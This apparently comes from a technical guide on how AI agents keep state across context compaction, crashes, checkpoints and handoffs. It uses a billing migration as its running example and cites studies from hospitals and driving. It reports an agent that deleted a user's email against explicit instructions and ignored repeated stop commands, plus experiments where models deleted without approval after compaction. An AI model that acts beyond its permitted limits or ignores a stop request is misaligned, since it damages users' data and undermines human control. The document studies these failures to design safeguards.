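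An agent may also follow the new instruction and forget the old ones. In the study by He and colleagues, the voice agents reported every required result in 80% of cases when the user made no changes. The rate fell to 74% when the user withdrew one of five requests, 68% when the user wanted one result first, and 59% when the user added a sixth request, partly because there was more to report. GPT Live 1.0, the best at resuming, still read out the withdrawn result in 60% of cases.

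Suppose the engineer announces during batch 9 of the migration that customers who have paid a year in advance count as annual. The agent has already switched six accounts in the batch, and two of them belong to such customers. Applying the rule only to the remaining 14 accounts would leave those two with the wrong billing period. The agent should reply with a list of the finished accounts that the change affects and confirm which of its earlier instructions still apply.

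### When compaction removes a rule

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, had started deleting her email against her instructions. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshot. Yue wrote that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. In the screenshot, she tells the agent three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop, but it continues to run commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. She shut down its processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

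The screenshot is good evidence that the agent ran deletion commands and ignored her messages. Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central reports hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The role of compaction is Yue's diagnosis, and she was unsure about part of it. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

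Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she wrote that the agent had gained her trust on email that didn't matter. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks gave her no evidence about long sessions. A migration trial that starts a new session for each batch would also leave long sessions untested.

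*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was told to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, though it can't confirm what happened in her case.

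In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. That figure may be too low for a leading model working on one task, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were small and the researchers made many of the long histories by joining unrelated conversations. Summaries by the larger GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation.

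Stronger models also lose rules, even when they do the task well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long research and programming tasks. Compacting the history earlier and more often made little difference to these two models' scores. But when agents had to rebuild existing programs while following three rules, such as staying off the internet, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two.

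The scores held up because the agents could reread their files to find out what they had done, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. After compaction, the migration agent can likewise look up which accounts it has switched, but not the specialist's request to leave customer 88 until Monday if she made it only in chat.

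Compacting earlier involves a tradeoff. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter histories kept more rules, about 90% in one setting. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and Salle and colleagues found in their tests that losses grew with each summary. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not improve its scores, though those scores were never sensitive to lost rules.

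Keeping the rules out of the summary works better. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts the rules from the conversation, stores them separately and adds them back after compaction. The tool kept more than 90% of the rules. The migration team already has a page of standing instructions, so the software could insert that page into the agent's context after every compaction, and people could add new rules to the page instead of giving them in chat.

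Reminding the agent is not enough to prevent actions that nobody can undo. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An email system that refuses to delete anything without a person's approval would have prevented all of these deletions.

### Restoring work after a failure

Some failures are as hard to notice as compaction. A separate study, also called *ContinuityBench* (2026), describes a voice agent whose model became unavailable for 11 seconds. The software switched to a backup model, and monitoring showed no problem. But the backup received none of the conversation, so the user had to start again. An agent partway through a long task might instead continue with part of its history missing, and the damage might appear only several steps later.

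Teams guard against failures with checkpoints, which are saved states from which interrupted work can resume. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) advises saving after a set number of units of work, because saving only at the end risks losing everything and saving after every step is excessive. He also recommends keeping a running log of the agent's actions outside the model, so that an agent starting a new session can reconstruct what happened. Deciding what to give a restarted agent from these records is much like deciding what to put in a handoff note.

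A checkpoint saves only part of what the agent depends on. Some systems save the conversation and the list of completed tasks, some save the agent's files, and some save the entire virtual computer. None of them can reverse changes in the outside world. For example, restoring an agent to its 2 p.m. checkpoint doesn't recall the emails it sent at 2:10.

This leads to a requirement that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call "execution continuity" in *Safe to Resume?*. The agent's memory, its approvals and the side effects it has caused must all be consistent with one possible history in which the work never stopped. Suppose a script approves the balances in batch 12, and a crash then returns the balance file to an earlier version but leaves the approval in place. Both the file and the approval are genuine, but the script never approved that version of the file.

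The researchers identified five ways in which restoring a checkpoint can break continuity. They then looked for these breaks in 1,735 runs across five common systems, restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint in each run.

| What goes wrong | Example from the migration | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent's notes return, but its file of balances doesn't | 67.2% |
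| The saved parts come from different moments | The notes record a check that the restored file predates | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A customer has opened a dispute since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| The agent repeats a step and gets a different result | It rewrites an email that the specialist has already approved | 67.7% |
| A side effect remains but the record of it is gone | An account is in the new system, but the agent's notes don't include it | 2.3% |

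The figures depend heavily on the tasks. The last problem was rare mainly because few tasks involved outside services, whereas the migration agent changes a live billing system hundreds of times. The shares count problems that could affect the outcome, many of which may have done no harm.

Vague wording in saved notes makes some of these problems more likely. The researchers found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, most often "now" and "current state". If the agent's notes read "the current batch is on hold", a session that resumes the next morning could apply that to the wrong batch. Writing "Batch 14 on hold since 15:42 on 3 June" avoids this ambiguity.

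### Making operations safe to repeat

Suppose the migration agent saves a checkpoint after each batch. It finishes batch 13, then crashes after writing 7 of the 20 accounts in batch 14 to the new system. Batch 14 consists of accounts 261 to 280, so 261 to 267 are in the new system and the other 13 are not.

If the agent restarts from its checkpoint and repeats the whole batch, it duplicates 7 accounts, and those customers may receive two invoices. If someone marks the batch as finished and the agent goes on to batch 15, the other 13 accounts never reach the new system.

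Saving progress after every account limits the error to one account but doesn't remove it. The agent has to write the account and record that it has done so, and it can crash between the two steps. If it writes first, account 267 may be in the new system but missing from the agent's record, so the agent writes it again when it resumes. If it records first, account 268 may be marked as done but never written, so the agent skips it.

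Wu, Li and colleagues tested whether an agent should record an action before or after taking it, using 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. When the agent acted first, recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93. The researchers caused every failure at the worst moment, so ordinary crashes would lead to these errors far less often, but the test shows that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

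Making the operation idempotent solves this problem, because an idempotent operation has the same effect whether the agent performs it once or several times. The agent gives each account a unique key, such as "migrate-267", and sends it with the account. The new system stores the key and does not create a second account with the same one.

| How the agent resumes | Accounts duplicated | Accounts lost |
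|---|---|---|
| Repeats batch 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Skips to batch 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Uses a record made after each write, with the last entry missing | 1 | 0 |
| Uses a record made before each write, with the last write missing | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats batch 14 with a unique key for each account | 0 | 0 |

With keys, the agent can send all 20 accounts again. The system recognises 7 and creates the other 13.

Each key has to be derived from the account, because if the agent generated a new key for each attempt, every retry would look like a new account. The new system also has to keep the keys for as long as anyone might restart the work. If the same key arrives again with different data, perhaps because the specialist credited the customer £40 in the meantime, the system should report the conflict to a person instead of ignoring the second version.

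The team should also count the accounts, because the script that compares balances might approve both copies of a duplicated account if each has the right balance. After batch 14, the new system should contain exactly 280 migrated accounts, each with a different key.

Not every service accepts such keys. An ordinary email program, for example, will send the same message twice if the agent asks it to. For services like this, the software running the agent can record each action before the agent takes it and record the result afterward. If a crash leaves an entry without a result, the action may or may not have happened. In the case of an email, the agent can check the sent folder, and ask a person if it still can't tell.

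### Resuming step by step

The migration team can use the same procedure after most interruptions. After the crash in batch 14, it would go like this:

1. **Stop.** The engineer blocks the agent's access to both billing systems and makes sure the old session has ended. A session that seems to have crashed may only be slow, and two sessions working on the same batch could interfere with each other.
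2. **List the side effects.** She takes these from the system's own log, because the agent's memory may be incomplete. The log shows seven writes and one message to the billing specialist. It shows no invoices.
3. **Inspect the live state.** With read-only access, the agent reads all 20 accounts in both systems and compares them with the list. This would reveal an eighth write that reached the new system but not the log.
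4. **Recheck approvals and instructions.** The agent reloads the page of standing instructions. Any approval from before the crash has lapsed, so it asks again if it still needs one.
5. **State the next step.** The agent writes: "Accounts 261 to 267 are in the new system. I will migrate 268 to 272 next, then wait for the script." The engineer can spot a misunderstanding here before it affects a customer.
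6. **Continue.** She restores write access, and the agent migrates those five accounts.

After a two-minute pause, most of this takes seconds. After compaction, the side effects are usually easy to look up, and the fourth step matters most because the summary may have left out a rule. The software can trigger that step automatically, which is useful because compaction may go unnoticed.

The engineer should also leave a short record of the recovery. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* recommends that evidence of recovery include the disruption, what had to be restored and how someone checked it. In this case, the record might read: "Crash at 15:42. 7 of 20 accounts written. Read all 20 in both systems before restarting."

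The team can rehearse all this before batch 1. An engineer could run ten practice batches on the copied billing systems, ending the agent's session at a random moment in each, and force a compaction in several others. She would then check that every account appears exactly once and that the agent still follows a rule given only at the start.

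## Handing unfinished work to the next agent or shift

At a handoff, work passes to someone who hasn't been doing it, whereas an agent recovering from a crash resumes its own task. When the day shift leaves at six, the migration passes to two people who haven't followed the afternoon's batches, and the agent may start a new session with none of the old one in its context. The receivers have only what the sender recorded and what they can find out for themselves.

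### What hospitals learned from shift changes

Hospital staff hand over patients at every change of shift, and a mistake in the handover can injure them. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition of handover as the transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability" for a patient's care. The receiver therefore takes on responsibility for the patient as well as information.

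Many hospitals use a format called I-PASS, whose name stands for its five parts:

| Part | In a hospital | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which batch could harm customers soonest |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | Which accounts have moved |
| Action list | What the next shift must do | Which accounts are left |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | What to do if the old system times out |
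| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points | The evening engineer restates the next step |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes how nine hospitals introduced I-PASS, a handoff format, to doctors in training on their children's wards. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format, and then counted errors again at the same time of year. The doctors also attended a workshop, practised with role play and received feedback from senior colleagues.

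Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no control group, so something else that changed over the same period might explain the improvement. But harm not caused by errors stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), so a general improvement in the patients' health is a less likely explanation. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, and medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed. Since the hospitals introduced the format and the training together, nobody can tell how much the format contributed.

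A later study, funded by the US agency AHRQ, extended I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including some for adults, in two 18-month waves (AHRQ, 2024). *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) reports that the share of written handoffs with all five key elements rose from 10% to 74%. Receivers repeated the main points in 83% of spoken handoffs, up from 31%. Harvard Medical School reports a 47% reduction in adverse events. That figure comes from error reports, so it may partly reflect how readily staff reported problems.

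Better handoff notes don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 handoffs. Eighteen months after the I-PASS training, eight of nine elements of the notes were still better than before, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. Many things besides handoffs affect those outcomes, and a study of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

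### When AI drafts the note

Some hospitals now have a language model draft the handoff note. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on three hospitals in Taiwan where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted each note from the patient's records and a nurse checked it before confirming. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift.

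Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts. The researchers did not measure how extensive the revisions were or whether patients fared better. They had only one month of data from before the change and no comparison group. At one hospital, the published numbers of revised drafts are identical in October and November for all three shifts, which suggests a copying error.

Saving time may not be the main benefit of AI-generated hospital summaries. According to epocrates, a study published in May 2026 found modest time savings, but the researchers thought the summaries might reduce burnout among doctors.

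An AI draft can also be worse than the note a person would have written. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, had three emergency doctors rate AI-written and doctor-written notes for 50 patients. The AI notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for safety, and the doctors' notes scored 4.50. In 13 of the 150 ratings of AI notes, the rater judged that an omission could cause serious harm, and in 11 that faulty logic could. No doctor's note received such a rating for either problem. Invented facts were rare and posed little or no risk. The researchers used a small model that is now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current drafts.

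Omissions were also a problem in newer software. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (January 2026), ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. They reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information, though one summary changed a "moderate" heart valve problem to "severe". Omissions are harder to catch because a receiver can check an entry that seems odd, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing one.

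None of these studies randomly assigned doctors or nurses to receive AI drafts. The University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial* does this with hospital doctors, who must review and edit any draft they use. The trial began in December 2025 with a target of 90 participants and was still recruiting in April 2026.

### How much work a record saves the next agent

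When the receiver is an agent, researchers can repeat the same handoff many times and change only the record. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) did this with 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. "Handoff debt" is their term for the extra effort a receiver spends rediscovering what the sender already knew.

The researchers interrupted the sender, a model called Qwen, at up to three points in each task: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 handoff points. At each one, three receiving models took over the same half-finished code with one of four kinds of record. The table gives the median number of events per takeover (an event is an action by the model or a response from a tool) and the share of tasks solved.

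| Record besides the code | Median length of first prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 characters | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full history | 87,000 | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 9,800 | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

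Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%. The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. They were statistically significant for all three receivers with the full history, but only for Devstral with summaries or structured notes.

Either kind of note added less than 3,000 characters to the typical first prompt, compared with about 80,000 for the full history. With notes, Qwen saved about three-quarters as many events as it did with the full history, and Devstral about half as many. A longer record does not necessarily mean more text to process overall, because a model processes its context again at every step and the full history led to fewer steps. Devstral processed the least text in total with the full history, and Qwen the least with a summary. These totals exclude writing the notes.

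The solved rates include 61 handoff points, out of 181, at which the sender had already solved the task. The receiver then only had to recognise this and avoid breaking anything. Summaries helped Devstral more with protecting finished work than with completing unfinished work. On the already solved tasks, it kept the working code intact in 98% of cases with a summary and 77% without a record. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. On the 110 tasks that still needed finishing, it solved 18 with a summary and 15 without.

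Receivers without a record needed the most events when they took over after a failed test. The code shows what the sender changed, but not which test failed or why the sender thought the change would help.

KC and Budathoki inspected individual runs and found that some notes omitted the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Some receivers trusted the sender's mistaken interpretation and continued with the wrong approach. The full history sometimes contained so many dead ends that the receiver had to spend effort sorting through them. In one task, only the receiver with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and what the sender was unsure about. In another, structured notes left the test status unclear and the receiver failed, while receivers with the summary or the full history succeeded.

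The reduction in events persisted when the researchers repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each and when they used Gemma and Devstral as senders. All three models are fairly small, and every run used the same type of agent software. A stronger receiver might need less help or make better use of a long history.

### What the receiver can't find out again

A programming agent can make up for a poor note by reading the code and running the tests, but some facts exist only in the earlier conversation. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. In 300, the receiving agent has to find the code relevant to an unsolved problem. The other 739 are artificial tasks in which it must continue from decisions and actions the sending agent has already taken. For example, a customer's address may already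 be up to date, leaving only the final report to write.

Six models took over the same work with different records. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the widest range on the 739 continuation tasks:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Recent transcript (the end of the history, word for word) | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Narrative summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
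| Structured state (facts, commitments, completed actions, remaining work) | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Target state (the expected facts and statuses) | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The last two columns differ so much because each task has between 8 and 17 requirements. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it would meet all ten only 60% of the time.

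The recent transcript, summary and structured state had the same length limit, so structured state did better because of how it used the space. Part of its lead over the summary came from the limit cutting off 284 summaries. On conversation and tool tasks where the summaries were complete, structured state still scored 3 points higher on average.

In KC and Budathoki's experiment, free-form summaries did about as well as structured notes. One possible reason this result differs from HSC-Bench's is that the receivers in the experiment could recover a missing detail from the code, while those in HSC-Bench's continuation tasks often couldn't. In the migration, the evening shift can look up which accounts are in the new system, but it can't look up a customer's request to wait until Friday if the specialist took it by phone and told only the agent.

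GPT-5.4 scored 57.9% with the full history and 85.3% with the target state, which shows that having all the information isn't enough. A receiver with the full history has to work out which facts are still current, which requests are complete and what remains. The target state gives it most of these conclusions. No real sender can supply a perfect target state, but a note that describes the current state directly saves the receiver from inferring it from hours of messages.

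The measured benefit of structured state depends on the scoring. Structured state raised the share of fully successful tasks for all six receivers, by 7 to 12 percentage points over the recent transcript. When Li and colleagues also required an order's status to match in a second field, GPT-5.4 still did 6 points better with structured state. The other five receivers appeared to do worse with it, though chance could explain four of those results. GPT-5.4 also helped to write and select the tasks, which may have favoured it.

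The best format also depends on the receiving model. Structured state raised the average score of another model, Kimi K2, by 6 points on conversation tasks but lowered it by 9 points on tasks that involved tools. Only 48 of the 739 tasks improved for all six models. A team should therefore test its notes with the model that will receive them, and test them again if it switches models.

### Why a receiver may repeat finished work

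Receivers occasionally repeated an action even when the record listed it as complete. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which both the recent transcript and the structured state recorded a finished address update. The six receivers repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs with structured state and never with the transcript. The repeats show that an accurate record can fail to prevent repetition, but since both happened on the same task, they don't show that structured state causes more of it.

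Across all the tool tasks, structured state raised receivers' accuracy in reporting which actions were complete from 77.3% to 87.3%. But it made almost no difference to how often the work stayed within the limit of one update (95.5% with the transcript and 95.3% with structured state).

There are at least two plausible reasons why a receiver repeats an action, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. First, the original instruction to change the address may still appear in the receiver's context beside the note, and the receiver has to connect the two to conclude that the instruction no longer calls for action. Second, the receiver may repeat an update to check that it worked.

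A handoff note should link each completed action to the request it satisfied and tell the receiver how to confirm the action without changing anything. For example, "Account 305 was switched at 17:02. To confirm, read the record in the new system. Do not repeat the switch" is better than "305 done".

### Whether to pass on the full history

Every receiver in both of these experiments did best with the full history. KC and Budathoki's three receivers each solved the most tasks with it, and Li and colleagues' six each completed the most continuation tasks. This seems to conflict with ContinuityBench, where adding the full history to a summary often didn't help.

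These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. In *Handoff Debt* and HSC-Bench, the history replaced a shorter record and could supply whatever that record left out. ContinuityBench added the history to a structured summary. If the summary already contains what the receiver needs, the history adds mainly old errors and dead ends.

These histories were also short enough for the receivers to take in. But a migration agent that has worked since nine in the morning may have a history that is too long for its context window, or that the software has already compacted.

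For long tasks, it seems sensible to pass on a short note with links to specific entries in the full log. If the evening engineer wonders why account 308 is on hold, she can open the 17:12 entry without reading the whole afternoon's log. There is little direct evidence for this. When Salle and colleagues gave agents a file with their full history, the agents' scores did not improve, so the links should lead to particular entries and not just to the file.

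### A handoff note for the migration

Suppose the day shift ends partway through batch 16, which covers accounts 301 to 320. The agent's session will end too, and the evening engineer will start a new one. At 17:50 on 3 June, the old session produces this note:

| Field | Filled in from | Entry for batch 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The migration plan | Accounts 301 to 320 are in the new system with the correct balances and billing periods. |
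| **Changes made** | The system's log | Switched 12 accounts: 301 to 307 and 309 to 313. |
| **Evidence** | The script's report | At 17:31 the script compared balances and billing periods for the first ten of these accounts and found no differences. It has not checked 312 or 313. |
| **Failed attempts** | The agent | Reading five accounts at once from the old system timed out at 17:05 and 17:20. Reading them one at a time works. |
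| **Open doubts** | The agent | Account 308 shows a £12 difference, possibly because of an old discount code. Account 317 has the same code. If it shows a difference, put it on hold too. |
| **Side effects** | The system's log | 12 records created in the new system. One message to the billing specialist about 308 at 17:14, no reply yet. No invoices or customer emails sent. |
| **Authority** | The team's permissions | The agent may switch monthly accounts, five at a time. It may not switch annual accounts or release invoices. Only the billing specialist can decide about 308. |
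| **Next step** | The agent | Switch 314 to 316, which completes the current group of five, then wait for the script. |

KC and Budathoki's structured notes similarly combined facts from the logs with the sender's own account. Software filled in the changed files and the latest test result, and a model described what it had tried and what remained uncertain. Taking facts from the log where possible limits the harm if the agent omits an action or wrongly reports one as finished. Only the agent can report what it suspected, and it should keep those suspicions out of the evidence field so that the receiver doesn't mistake them for facts.

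The evidence field needs the name of the check, when it ran and the accounts it covered. "All balances verified" would hide the two unchecked accounts. Failed attempts are easy to leave out because they produced nothing, but without a record of the failed attempt, the new session would probably try reading five accounts at once and hit the same timeout.

The side effects and changes overlap here because every account the agent switches creates a record in the new system. They still need separate fields. The message to the specialist isn't progress on the batch, but if the new session doesn't know about it, the specialist may get the same question twice. It also helps to state what has not happened, such as "No invoices sent", because a blank space could mean that nobody looked.

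The authority field records what the new session may do, but it doesn't grant permission, and the old session's one-off approvals don't carry over. It also lists the decisions the evening shift can't make, such as what to do about account 308.

If several batches were unfinished, the sender would put the most urgent first, as clinicians using I-PASS do with the sickest patients. A batch of invoices due out at seven would come before one that nobody will touch until morning.

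### How the receiver checks the note before acting

KC and Budathoki told their receivers to treat the notes as historical evidence and to check important claims against the current code. Verifying every entry would repeat the work the notes are meant to save, so the receiver can concentrate on entries that would cause harm if wrong, such as those about completed changes, side effects and permissions. A mistaken entry about a timeout wastes a few minutes at most.

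The evening engineer starts the new session with read-only access. She and the agent check the note against the systems themselves:

| Entry | How they check it | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| 12 accounts switched | Count the accounts in the new system: 300 from earlier batches and 12 from this one should make 312 | There are 313, and the log shows that the old session switched account 314 at 17:52 |
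| Ten accounts match | Run the script again, since it only reads the records | All ten still match |
| No invoices sent | Look at the new system's list of sent invoices | The list has none from batch 16 |
| Permissions | Read the page of standing instructions | At 17:55 the specialist asked the team to leave account 318 until Friday |
| Next step: switch 314 to 316 | Compare with the findings above | Only 315 and 316 remain in this group |

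The note was accurate at 17:50, but the old session kept working for two more minutes. If the new session had followed the note exactly, it would have tried to switch account 314 again. The unique key would have prevented a duplicate here, but an email would have gone out twice. The day engineer should have blocked the old session's write access before it produced the note.

Even a careful rereading of the note would not have revealed either change. The extra account showed up in the count, and the request about 318 was in the standing instructions. Checking the systems is also the best protection against omissions, the weakness doctors found in AI-written summaries.

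The new session then restates the handoff, as the receiver does in I-PASS's synthesis step: "13 accounts are in the new system. 308 waits for the specialist, and 318 waits until Friday. I will switch 315 and 316, then wait for the script." Both engineers read this while the day engineer is still there to answer questions. A restatement in the receiver's own words is more useful than "understood", because a misunderstanding shows up in the stated next step. But it proves only that the receiver has read the information. In HSC-Bench, receivers got better at reporting completed actions but not at staying within the limit on updates, so the engineer should also watch the first two accounts go through.

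She then accepts the handoff in the team channel and restores write access. Until she does, the day engineer remains responsible and the agent stays paused. Without explicit acceptance, each engineer could assume the other was watching the batch.

The migration will probably go through several handoffs, and an error in one note can pass into the next. Li and colleagues, who tested only single handoffs, warn that if one model wrongly reports an operation as complete, a later model may skip it. The software should therefore fill in the changes and side effects from the system's log at every handoff, and never copy them from the previous note. But the doubt about the discount code should stay in every note, with the date someone first raised it, until the specialist settles it.

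## Handing control to a person at short notice

Sometimes there isn't time for a careful handoff. Suppose that at 18:50 the migration agent finds that the 40 accounts in two finished batches have lost their customers' discounts. The script approved them because it compares balances and billing periods but not discounts. The new system will start its billing run at 19:00. The agent isn't allowed to change discounts or stop the run. The evening engineer can do both, but she is busy.

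She can't take over at once, even from the next desk. She has to notice the alert, work out what has happened and what will happen next, choose a remedy and carry it out. If noticing takes 2 minutes, understanding the problem and choosing a remedy takes 12, and acting takes 5, she needs 19 minutes. The invoices start going out after 10, when she is still 4 minutes away from choosing a remedy.

The person taking over spends most of the 19 minutes rebuilding situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what it means. Someone who had switched the accounts herself would already have most of it. Someone who had watched the agent switch them would have less, and someone doing other work might have none.

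### How long drivers take

The best measurements come from experiments in which a driver has to take over from a car that is driving itself. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or the event that calls for a takeover, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

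Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one study, they braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, while in another, which gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time partly measures what they chose to do rather than how fast they could have taken over.

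Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Doing a visual task hands-free | 0.29 s longer |
| Having more time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| Getting a request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 s shorter (few studies) |

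Average takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Conditions with longer average times also had a much wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted at all. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time limit. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

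In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The faster takeovers may not have caused the crashes, since a dangerous situation can both hurry the driver and make a crash more likely. The two reviews also differ on urgency, which was associated with shorter times in the larger review and longer times in the other.

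### A request, a wait and a safe stop

Carmakers can't assume that every driver will respond in time. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads, and it requires them to cope with a driver who does nothing:

1. **Request.** When an unplanned problem arises, such as missing lane markings, the car asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving, but switches off films and other distractions on its own screens.
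2. **Escalation.** The warning becomes more insistent within 4 seconds.
3. **Minimum-risk manoeuvre.** If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.
4. **Standstill.** The car stays where it is until a person moves it.

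The 10 seconds are a minimum wait, and nothing guarantees that the driver will be ready by then. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the rule requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The request therefore has to come at least 19 seconds, or about 524 metres, before the exit.

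The car also has to monitor the driver. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request to take over, the system switches off only after confirming that the driver is paying attention, for example that they are looking at the road.

These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* summarises four later supplements, the latest from June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the 4-second or 10-second limit. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

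### A sudden handback with confusing information

An aircraft can't pull over, so its crew has to take control in whatever state the automation leaves it. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 report by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

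The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute, but the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid. It could then start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

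The BEA also pointed to gaps in training, including a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, so better information alone might not have saved the aircraft. The accident shows that four minutes can be too short even for trained pilots already in their seats.

The migration could produce a milder version of the same problem. If the old billing system starts returning out-of-date balances, the agent might send 20 reports of mismatches, and the engineer might start "correcting" 20 accounts that were already right. A single alert would help her more: "The old system has returned yesterday's balances since 18:40. Do not correct accounts until it recovers."

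### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The driving figures don't apply directly to office work. A driver who looks up sees most of what matters through the windscreen, but the engineer needs minutes to take over because she has to piece together the state of 40 accounts from two billing systems, a log and a channel. Drivers also already know how to drive, whereas an engineer may have to repair code or settings that an agent wrote and she has never seen.

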